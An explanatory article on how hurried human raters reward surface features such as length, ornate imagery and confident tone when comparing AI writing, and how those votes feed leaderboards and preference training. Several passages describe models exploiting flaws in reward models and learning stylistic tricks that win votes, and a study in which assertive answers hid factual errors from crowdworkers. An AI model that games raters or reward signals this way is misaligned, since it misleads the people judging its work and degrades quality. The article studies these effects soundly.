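# Rater shortcuts and surface-feature bias in human judgements of AI writing

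## How people are asked to compare model writing

Much of the text that people request from language models can't be checked against an answer key. A computer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test for a short story or a letter of condolence, so developers and researchers ask people to judge the writing. They mostly use pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two texts written for the same request and says which is better. That person is called a "rater", whether they are a paid worker, a voter on a public website or a professional in the field.

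People's choices between model responses produce the public rankings that buyers and investors consult, and are also used to train new models to match human preferences. Raters in a hurry may judge by surface features, which are properties a reader can notice without following the content closely, such as length, bold type, a warm or confident tone, and ornate imagery. Judging by such a feature instead of checking the quality behind it is a shortcut. It results in surface-feature bias if the feature affects judgements more than it improves the text. The risk depends partly on who compares the responses and what they are asked to do.

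### One request, start to finish

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, includes an invented but typical request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Suppose someone types it into an arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The most prominent is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Two bear stories appear side by side. In the site's 2023–24 version, described in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the visitor could continue the conversation before choosing one of the stories, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site revealed the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*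 (2026) describes the same order today, with two new models drawn after each vote. A statistical formula turns the votes into one rating per model, and the ratings into a leaderboard. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company also shares some of the feedback with model developers, so a vote for one bear story can affect later models.

Ouyang and colleagues, working at an AI developer, asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time. This is quicker than showing pairs, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. They used the rankings to train a second model to predict the contractors' choices, then used that model to train the one that wrote the answers.

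An arena visitor who asks for a bear story knows what kind they want, but a contractor has to judge a story someone else asked for. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to infer what the writer of each request wanted, and conceded that they could be wrong. This seems to be a real problem for fiction, since a one-line request could come from a parent who wants a bedtime story or a teacher who wants a parody.

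### Who the raters are

Arena voters are volunteers, and nothing obliges them to finish reading either response. When LMArena became a company, it argued that unpaid votes are better because they come from "genuine interest", which may be true. The instructions only ask voters to dig into the responses and pick the one that best fits their needs. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that the French government's arena of the same name doesn't require an account and offers no badges or voter rankings. Scale AI, a data company with its own arena, checks more. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes verified users with one account each. They were mostly casual users, since about 60% had taken part in three comparisons or fewer, but they were hardly a cross-section of the public, with a median age of 31 and nearly 89% holding a college degree.

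Crowdworkers do short paid tasks through a recruitment website. For *PATS* (2026), a study of AI tutors, researchers hired 120 teachers on Prolific at £9 an hour and asked which of two tutoring conversations gave the better learning experience. At least three people judged each pair, and the researchers included a few pairs in which one conversation was obviously better, to catch inattentive raters. *DARC* (2026) describes similar checks, including items with instructions to choose a particular answer. These checks catch raters who read nothing, but someone who skims both texts and picks the more impressive-looking one would probably pass.

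Trained contractors get more instruction and stay longer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 after a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Projects have since grown larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of some 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, with three to five people rating each pair. Raters had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and they could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. One of the two firms that managed them committed to paying at least the local minimum wage; the other set pay by project, skill and regional living costs.

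Working conditions on commercial rating projects can be worse than a paper's methods section suggests. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who worked for Mercor, a data company that had advertised copywriting work from $45 an hour. She had to install monitoring software, and managers referred to the developer only as "the client". On her second project, she graded chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the bot followed instructions. She started on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing up, and kept going until she had to sleep. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among data workers' complaints.

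Professionals judge work in their own field. Law-firm lawyers took part in *JudgmentBench* (2026) unpaid, as part of their firms' pro bono practice, while participants recruited through a data company typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. Commercial rates can be higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. Pay also varies widely within a field. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, on 4 December 2026 the rates advertised to US residents for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest-paying. These rates do not indicate how many minutes a rater spends on a pair.

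### What the screen asks

Most comparisons are blind, because a famous name might win votes by itself. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes are used only for research. Even in a blind comparison, a regular user may recognise a model by its habits. Researchers usually also randomise which response appears on which side, in case raters favour one side.

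Designs differ more over whether a rater may decline to choose. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of model-written stories with trained English and psychology students as raters, forced a choice every time. *PATS* offered "No Preference" but discouraged it. Wang and colleagues used a graded scale, from slightly better to much better on either side, with no midpoint, plus an option to declare neither answer valid. Scale AI offers two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". A forced choice yields some information from every pair, but a rater who sees no difference can easily default to the longer or prettier text. Allowing ties avoids that problem, but analysts must then decide how to count them. Scale AI's formula treats a tie as half a win for each side, while other analysts drop ties.

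A vote of "both are bad" judges the two texts against the voter's own standard rather than against each other, and that standard can change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is a good reason to use relative choices for comparisons over time, although those choices could still be consistently wrong.

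Raters who give only an overall verdict must decide for themselves how much each quality counts. The story study asked raters to compare each pair on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotion provocation, narrative complexity, and overall preference. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) separated how well a piece followed its constraints from how good it was as creative writing. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked which of two forum answers looked more like the work of a real user and which one the rater would like or endorse. In *PADMÉ* (2026), raters compared conversations with AI agents on one named criterion and ignored the rest, even when the conversation that did better on that criterion had failed at its task. They also marked whether they were guessing, leaning or certain.

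Under Wang and colleagues' guidelines, raters scored each answer for verbosity as well as correctness, coherence and helpfulness. The instructions defined a verbose answer as one that was long relative to the request, whether because of repetition or rich detail, so the verbosity score described length without judging quality. Scoring qualities separately doesn't guarantee that raters judge them separately, however. A rater charmed by a story may tick "empathy" and "complexity" because of that charm.

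Studies also differ in how much a rater sees before choosing. Many show one request and two answers. compar:IA lets people react to single messages or vote on a whole conversation. Wang and colleagues showed the earlier conversation but asked raters to judge only the last reply. Scale AI interrupts a chat to offer the user a comparison, which the user can skip before seeing either answer. If the user accepts, the current model and a rival both answer, and the chat continues from the winning reply. Longer exposure gives raters the chance to find out that an attractive first answer was no use, but their judgements then reflect both the quality of the text and the course the conversation happened to take.

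### From votes to ratings

The usual way to turn wins and losses into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula published in 1952. It gives each competitor one number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give one half. Only the difference between a and b matters, so analysts can fix the zero wherever they like. A computer then searches for the set of strengths under which the observed votes would have been most probable. A and B need never have met, provided that other models link them.

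Leaderboards convert these strengths to a scale borrowed from chess. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses a version for compar:IA in which the average model is rated 1000 and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated model. The odds for any gap are 10 to the power of (gap ÷ 400). A gap of 100 points therefore gives odds of about 1.78 to 1, which means the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the time (1.78 ÷ 2.78) and the lower-rated model wins the other 36%.

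Gaps at the top are often smaller than that. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that, when they wrote, Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes. That is a gap of about 56 points. Chance can noticeably affect estimates of gaps this small. If two models met 100 times and split the votes 64 to 36, the best estimate of the gap would be 100 points, but the 95% interval would run from roughly 30 to 170. Hays and colleagues report that a pair of models on Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes, while each model has thousands to tens of thousands across all its pairs.

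More votes shrink that uncertainty, but they don't remove a preference that most voters share, because the formula has no information about why a text won. Analysts can add measured differences in length or formatting to the formula, an extension called style control. The basic formula also assumes that each model has a single strength across all voters and requests. That is a strong assumption for fiction, where one reader may find a passage lyrical and another may find it overwritten.

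### Agreement and validity

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines inter-rater agreement as the chance that two randomly picked judges give the same answer on a randomly picked question. The figure depends on whether ties are counted. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so many researchers report kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. For a two-way choice with evenly split answers, 72.6% agreement is a kappa of about 0.45. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, but the two figures are not comparable because Wang and colleagues used a version of kappa that counts small disagreements less heavily. They also calculated it after keeping only the three closest ratings for each pair and discarding pairs on which even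 those three were far apart.

Raters can agree with each other because they take the same shortcut, and careful raters can disagree because their tastes differ, so agreement alone doesn't show whether raters are right or careful. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in an early set of votes. Experts agreed with ordinary voters in 72% to 83% of cases, somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The paper attributes the shortfall mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Experts disagreed with each other mostly because the request had no single right answer.

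Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. An arena that claims to measure preference can meet this standard fairly easily, and compar:IA's operators are careful to claim no more than that. Validity becomes a problem when a reader of the leaderboard takes "preferred" to mean "more accurate" or "better written". One check is to compare the votes with a measure that doesn't come from votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared compar:IA's unadjusted ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 over 38 models, where 1 would mean an identical order. So the votes carry information about general ability, but checking whether they pick out the better bear story would require a separate measure of story quality.

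### From choices to training

A reward model is trained on human choices to predict which text people will prefer. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to individual texts instead of whole models. Their reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were in its training data, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another. The training data records which text raters chose but not why. If the winning stories tend to be longer, length will help the model predict choices, whatever the raters had in mind.

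Preference training adjusts a language model towards outputs that people, or a reward model, prefer. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model discourages answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Raters preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3 without this training, which had more than a hundred times as many. A later method, direct preference optimisation, trains on the chosen and rejected texts without a separate reward model. Both methods reward the model for producing what raters favour, even if they favour it only slightly.

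### Taste, error and second thoughts

Discussions of rater bias often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that raters like a feature, that the feature misleads them about quality, and that they would change their minds after reading more closely.

If raters keep choosing the bear story with richer imagery, they may like the imagery itself, or the model that writes rich imagery may also plot better. In the second case, plotting would be a confounder, a third factor that affects both the feature and the vote. Zilinskas and colleagues face this problem with formatting and conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed can settle it. For the bear story, that means writing one plot in two versions, plain and ornate, and assigning them to raters at random. If the ornate version wins, raters like ornament, which is not in itself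 a mistake.

To show that ornament misleads raters, a researcher needs a standard of quality that doesn't come from the same votes. Sometimes the request provides one. Suppose it asks for a story in which a bear returns home, and both an ornate story and a plain one leave the bear on the beach. If raters mark the ornate story as following the request more often than the plain one, they have made an error and the ornament contributed to it. Researchers can test factual answers in the same way. Literary quality is much harder to test, because imagery can be part of what makes a story good. Expert readers can give a second opinion, but they may differ from lay readers only in taste.

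The claim about second thoughts concerns the same rater at two levels of attention. In Chen and colleagues' account of a vote, the quality a voter perceives depends on the answer, the task and how closely the voter looks. Vote counts alone don't show how closely voters looked. To test the claim, researchers could ask raters to choose, read again with more time or with questions about the plot, and then choose again. They would also need a comparison group that simply votes twice, since some people switch for no particular reason. If the careful readers move away from the ornate story more than the comparison group does, the first vote was at least partly a shortcut. If they still prefer the ornate story, that may be their taste, or they may be unable to see its fault however long they look. A lay reader might have the same difficulty with a fluent but wrong answer about a medicine, and more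 reading time wouldn't help them find the error.

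## Why a hurried reader might reward surface features

Most adults would need between four and six minutes to read two 600-word stories properly, which is longer than many people would guess. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. He estimates that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, well below the 300 that researchers had often quoted. At the fiction average, the two stories take just over four and a half minutes. People reading in a second language are slower. These times cover one straight read, without going back to compare passages or writing a sentence to justify the choice.

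Raters paid a flat fee per comparison earn more by working faster. If a project pays 75p a pair, a worker who spends five minutes on each pair earns £9 an hour, while one who decides in 30 seconds earns £90 an hour as long as nobody notices. Arena visitors have no money at stake, but they also lose nothing by voting early.

### What thirty seconds can show

A rater reading at the average speed for fiction gets through 130 words in 30 seconds, about 65 from each story, or a ninth of the text. The reading researcher Ronald Carver put skimming at 450 words a minute, which would cover just under a fifth of each story. That figure is only a rough guide, because Brysbaert rejects Carver's theory that readers shift between distinct gears.

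A rater who reads a ninth of the bear story can see its layout, approximate length, tone and whether it has a striking first line. They can also catch some serious faults, such as the story being about a wolf instead of a bear. But they won't see that a bear who can't swim in the opening paragraph swims out to rescue the seal on the last page. A rater who skips to the ending can check that the bear gets home, but not whether anything in the middle gave it a reason to go. Longer stories make this worse because they take more time to read in full, while a first glance takes the same time.

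### What psychology suggests

A first look still has some value, because visible features are often clues to hidden ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, apply to AI ratings an idea that they trace to a 1955 paper by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. In this "lens model", a judge can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly and has to infer it from cues. If x₁, x₂ and so on stand for cues such as length or vividness, a simple version consists of two sums:

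quality = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …

judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Surface-feature bias means that a rater gives a surface feature more weight than is justified by how much it indicates about quality. Researchers can estimate the weight a rater gives each feature from many of that person's judgements. To estimate how much each feature indicates about quality, they also need a separate measure of quality.

Relying on a cue can be sensible. Suppose the story with the more vivid opening also has the better plot in 60 of every 100 pairs. A rater who always picks the more vivid opening finds the better plot 60% of the time, with a tenth of the effort. That is reasonable for someone choosing a story to read on a train, but less so for a developer, because a model trained on those choices may learn to write vivid openings whether or not a good plot follows. If it does, the cue's accuracy falls towards 50%,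 and raters who haven't noticed keep using it.

Ease of reading, or "processing fluency", is another cue. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer for the finding that how easy a message is to read shapes impressions of its quality, whatever its substance. Short paragraphs, clear headings and familiar phrasing should therefore make a text seem better. A sentence packed with metaphors is usually harder to read than a plain one, so fluency would seem to favour the plain bear story. Stock words like "whisper" and "echo" may be easy to read even when the sentence has no clear meaning, but that is a guess.

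The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression to colour ratings of particular qualities. Psychologists usually cite Edward Thorndike's 1920 paper for it, but Frederic Wells had described the problem earlier, in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* (1907). He had 20 people at an English club at Columbia University, nearly all graduate students, rank ten American authors for general merit and then for ten qualities, including charm, clearness and originality. Wells noticed that an author's general standing tended to influence his ranking on single qualities, especially vaguely defined ones. He doubted that this had distorted his own data much, except perhaps the rankings for "proportion".

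Wells also found that general merit correlated closely with "euphony" and "finish", roughly sound and polish, and hardly at all with clearness. He presumed that the graders gave sound and polish too much weight. But he also wrote that a critic would have to show why someone who judges literature by its clearness has poorer judgement than someone who judges it by its imagination. Deciding which qualities should count most is also difficult with model writing. His study suggests that literary training doesn't remove the halo effect, although his graders were ranking famous authors, not texts in front of them. Similar ratings across qualities also don't prove that there is a halo effect, because a good writer is often good at several things. A cleaner test would change one quality of a text and check whether ratings of the others change.

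Satisficing means settling for an answer that is good enough. In *Satisficing* (1987), Krosnick and Alwin used data from the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States to examine whether people do this when the best answer demands a lot of thought and motivation. Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) distinguishes people who search their memory incompletely or in a biased way from people who don't search it at all. In a pairwise comparison, the first kind of rater would read only the two openings and pick the more impressive one, and the second would click at random.

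Raters who always choose the longer answer can distort a leaderboard more than raters who click at random. Suppose careful raters prefer model A to model B 64% of the time, a gap of about 100 points on the Elo scale. If a fifth of raters click at random, A's share falls to 61.2% and the gap to about 79 points. If that fifth instead always choose the longer answer, and B's answer is always longer, A's share falls to 51.2% and the gap to about 8 points.

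### The argument about "eyeball kicks"

Some critics think that hurried readers have already shaped the style of model-written fiction. In 2025 the blogger Nostalgebraist published "hydrogen jukeboxes", an essay about stories by DeepSeek's R1 model and an experimental OpenAI model trained to write fiction. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, summarises the essay and builds a theory of taste on it. Nostalgebraist complains that the models cram their stories with "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy phrases that grab a reader at once. Many join something abstract to something a reader could see or touch. Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, also list recurring images, including shadows, echoes, whispers and rivers.

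In one example, a jar holding Sam's laughter has shattered, and another character finds "the sound pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber, thick and slow". The image is impressive at first because it makes a sound visible, the colour is warm, and the loss is easy to feel. On rereading, it seems less precise, because thickness and slowness suit honey but have no obvious connection with a laugh. The sentence would work just as well with Sam's voice, or even Sam's silence. A generous reader could answer that a laugh kept in a jar has thickened with age, like a preserve. Whether that defence holds depends on what the story later does with the jar, which a reader who stops after 30 seconds won't see.

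Alexander concedes that R1's phrases aren't so bad individually, but says they grate when they appear every three sentences. He argues that a limited model under strong pressure to perform, judged by raters with minimal training, learns a few easy tricks that work on untrained readers. He compares this to a Kenyan writer's account of school composition exams, for which pupils memorised lists of "wow words" to impress the examiner. On this view, bad taste is the overuse of simple effects that almost everyone naturally likes, until people with long experience of the form can't stand them.

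If the fault is overuse, a pairwise comparison is poorly suited to detecting it. One critic Alexander quotes estimated that a reader needs about ten R1 samples to recognise its style on sight, but a rater usually sees only one story from each model. Even a rater who reads both stories carefully may have no reason to mark down an image that the model will repeat in its next five stories.

### Did raters cause the style?

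Alexander says only that human ratings "likely" shaped the two models. OpenAI has not published the instructions or data behind its fiction model. DeepSeek has published a good deal about R1, and most of it is evidence against his claim.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised. The developers dropped pairs with small score differences and kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall, to limit any bias towards long answers. They used the reward model on requests that included creative writing. They added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead R1 to exploit flaws in the reward model.

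People did contribute to R1. Annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a more conversational style and checked other training examples, and R1 also learned from writing examples first collected for V3. Human taste could have entered through any of these, or through V3's own judgements. But *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in V3's own training, which used V3's votes on answers to open-ended questions as feedback. The report also casts doubt on Alexander's description of R1 as a small model. V3, which shares R1's base model, has 671 billion parameters, though it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

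Language models that judge writing in place of people (LLM judges) may favour the same effects. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports an experiment by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich. He took three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera, and produced increasingly far-fetched versions with bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He then asked OpenAI's models to score them out of ten for literary quality. Versions of GPT-5 up to GPT-5.4 consistently scored the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on.

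The result shows that an evaluator can reward empty ornament without being in a hurry, since a language model processes every word of a three-sentence text. It doesn't show that R1 learned its style from V3, because the models tested were OpenAI's. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, who was not involved, told the news agency AFP that it was not clear to him that humans are so very different from language models. Heilig's experiment can't settle that without human readers scoring the same sentences.

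The style could also come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict a vast collection of existing text. That text includes plenty of overwritten fiction, and a person who asks for something "literary" may get an average of what writers produce when they try to be literary. Preference training does change style, but we can't tell from the change alone whether human raters, LLM judges or the developers' own examples caused it. One way to find out would be to train copies of the same model on choices from hurried raters, careful raters and an LLM judge, then count the eyeball kicks in each copy's stories.

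### Is refined taste worth having?

Alexander only partly sides with the critics. He thinks the best argument for refined taste is that people who have it claim to get more pleasure from sophisticated art than others get from easy tricks, but he doubts the claim. People with refined taste seem to him to spend most of their time calling one another's art bad, while his small daughter enjoys a song about a train more than he remembers enjoying anything. He also imagines a superintelligence that finds the finest human techniques as crude as glitter. People would not have to give up their favourite art because of that, so he asks why ordinary readers should give up theirs because an expert is bored.

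The observation about his daughter is weak evidence because it compares a toddler's visible delight with an adult's memory. But his question about boredom is hard to answer for anyone who wants to treat expert judgements as correct. If a lay reader would enjoy the ornate bear story just as much after reading it carefully, the vote accurately reflects their taste, though it may poorly predict how they will feel about the style after months of using the same model.

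### Four predictions

If hurried readers reward surface features, changing only the style of a text should change their choices. For example, votes between a plain and an ornate version of the same story about a bear should not split evenly. If the votes did split evenly, any success that ornate stories have in ordinary votes would probably be due to a confounder, such as better plotting.

If raters reward surface features because they are hurried, more reading time should weaken the effect. Suppose the ornate version of a response wins 62% of votes after 30 seconds and 54% among raters who have read to the end. The eight-point drop would estimate how much the shortcut contributed, and the remaining four points above an even split could be taste. This prediction follows most directly from satisficing. It follows much less clearly from the halo effect or processing fluency, which might also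 influence careful readers, so a style effect that persisted with extra time would not rule those out. Experimenters would also have to check that raters spent the extra time reading.

Expert readers should differ from lay readers, either because their training helps them spot empty images faster or because they have seen too many of them. If training explains the difference, a poetry editor should see through the amber sentence even on a first encounter with model-written fiction. But a lay reader who has read a hundred R1 stories should dislike it as much as the editor does if the cause is exposure. Finding only that the two groups disagree would not show which explanation is right.

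The last prediction is that surface features lose their appeal with repeated exposure. This runs against the mere exposure effect, a well-known finding that people come to like things more as they see them more often. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) asked whether the effect extends to bad art, comparing landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais with landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work many critics regard as kitsch.

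People liked Kinkade's paintings less after repeated viewing. The University of Leeds reported in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* that people came to like Millais's paintings more, whereas Big Think described little or no change. Big Think also noted that viewers had slightly preferred Kinkade at first, which is the pattern Alexander's theory would predict.

Results for paintings may not apply to stories, however, and people can tire of almost anything. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* cites a 2017 analysis of 268 exposure curves, in which liking rose with repetition, peaked and then declined. A fair test for fiction would therefore give people many plain stories and many ornate ones, and check whether they tire of the ornate ones sooner.

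## Experiments that change the style of a text

An experiment that changes only the style of a story can show whether ornate stories win arena votes because of the ornament or because the models that produce them also write better plots. The votes alone can't separate these two explanations.

Comparing texts by different writers doesn't isolate the effect of style, even when the lengths match. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 people in the United States pairs of articles that checked the same COVID-19 claim, one written by a professional fact-checker and the other by a language model. Participants didn't know that AI was involved. About 62% preferred the model's articles for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. Many praised the neutral tone and tidy structure,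 but the articles also differed in content, so it's unclear how much the style contributed.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They asked five language models, all now obsolete, for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative, sound cautious and uncertain, use words a child would know, or use an expert's technical terms. Some answers had no added instruction. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although the group also rated simpler answers as less assertive.

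Changing the tone might also affect how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
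| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. This is a measurement error rather than a difference in taste, because a claim about how to make sloe gin is right or wrong whoever reads it. The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the pay was 60p a pair and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. That implies they spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

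The instructions changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The gap between the two columns, 22 points for assertive answers and five for cautious ones, therefore matters more than either column alone. The researchers' own percentages are rough because 300 answers across five styles leaves at most 60 per style. The percentages are consistent with 14 faulty answers out of 57 for the assertive style and six out of 48 for the cautious one. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were testing, and they describe their checks as useful but not strictly unbiased.

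A separate part of the study examined which errors lower an overall score. Crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and other crowdworkers scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error reduced the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistency, which here means misrepresenting information in the request. These estimates cover only errors that crowdworkers noticed, and the table suggests that they missed most factual ones.

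This part of the study also produced some evidence of a halo effect. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though pairing an answer with the wrong request changes neither its factual accuracy nor its consistency.

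### Words that models overuse

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, changed only a few words rather than the whole tone of a text. They tested whether people prefer scientific abstracts with more of the words that language models overuse.

To identify words that a model uses more after further training, Juzek and Ward took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and gave the first half of each to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 to continue. Llama Base was trained only to predict text. Llama Instruct had further training, including preference training. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's continuations and 124.9 times in Instruct's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used all but one of them more often than the scientists who wrote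 the original abstracts. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause. The comparison can't prove this, because Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, use tools and avoid harm.

They gave each word a score equal to its percentage increase divided by 1,000. For "underscore", the calculation is:

(124.9 − 4.3) ÷ 4.3 ≈ 28, or an increase of about 2,800%, which gives a score of 2.8

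An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Reliance" scores 3.2, so an abstract that uses "reliance" and "underscore" once each scores 6.0 before its other words add their small amounts. The weakness of this method is that it gives very high scores to words Base rarely used. A rate of 0.6 per million in a collection of 2.3 million words is one or two uses, so if Base had used "nuanced" once more, the word's score would have been much lower. "Radar" scores 2.6 only because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

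Juzek and Ward reduced 50 other abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded any shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, and any containing words such as "delve" that people already associate with AI. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts written from the same keywords and kept 30 pairs with large differences in score and similar lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged a score of 7.2 and a length of 105 words, compared with 1.7 and 104 for the low-scoring ones.

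AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people there through Prolific, all from countries where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% were in Africa. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs, with the sides randomised, and said which version they preferred overall.

After exclusions, participants chose the word-heavy version in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings and the plainer version in 47.6%. On a leaderboard, that would be a gap of about 17 points. According to the main statistical test, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if people had no preference. But the test treats every rating as independent, even though each person gave up to 20 ratings, all drawn from the same 30 pairs.

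Juzek and Ward also ran an analysis that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 1.6 points. They report this result as highly significant, but their test compares the share with zero instead of with 50%, which would mean no preference. The share is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 55.5%. A slight preference for these words is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the paper suggests.

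In a comparison they hadn't planned, Juzek and Ward also found that the word-heavy version won only 46.6% of ratings when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. "Nuanced" has a score of 8.3, more than the average total for a word-heavy abstract, so these pairs had some of the largest differences in score. If the reversal isn't chance, people may like such words until one of them stands out. Juzek and Ward suggest this explanation but say it needs more data.

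### When careless raters are left out

The experiment excluded 187 of its 400 participants (46.8%). Eleven had completed fewer than ten items. Another 158 failed a check in which a sentence in the middle of a text told them to click the left button. The remaining 18 had answered too quickly on five or more items.

Juzek and Ward set the limit for "too quickly" at 40% of the minimum time suggested by earlier research on reading, which was 225 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per character. The lower limit allowed for people who decide after reading only part of each abstract. For a pair of abstracts with 1,500 characters in total, the minimum is about 38 seconds and the limit about 15, while an average reader would need 53 seconds to read both once. Zhou and colleagues similarly required more than five minutes in total for five pairs of articles that would take an average reader over 14 minutes.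 Like other attention checks, both rules can let a skimmer through.

Excluding careless people makes sense in a study of what readers think of a text, but less so in one meant to imitate paid rating work, where carelessness may contribute to the bias. The effect on the result depends on how the excluded people chose. If all 187 had clicked at random and given as many ratings each as the others, including them would have lowered the word-heavy share from 52.4% to about 51.3%. If they had skimmed and picked whichever abstract sounded more impressive, choosing the word-heavy version 60% of the time, including them would have raised it to about 56%.

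The second possibility is plausible because a rater who reads only the two openings will miss the instruction check, a sentence in the middle of a text. So 52.4% is best read as an estimate for fairly attentive people. Juzek and Ward list skimming, age, location and dialect as possible reasons for the raters' preference, and leave it to future research to decide among them. Analysing the discarded ratings separately would be an easy way to start.

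### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

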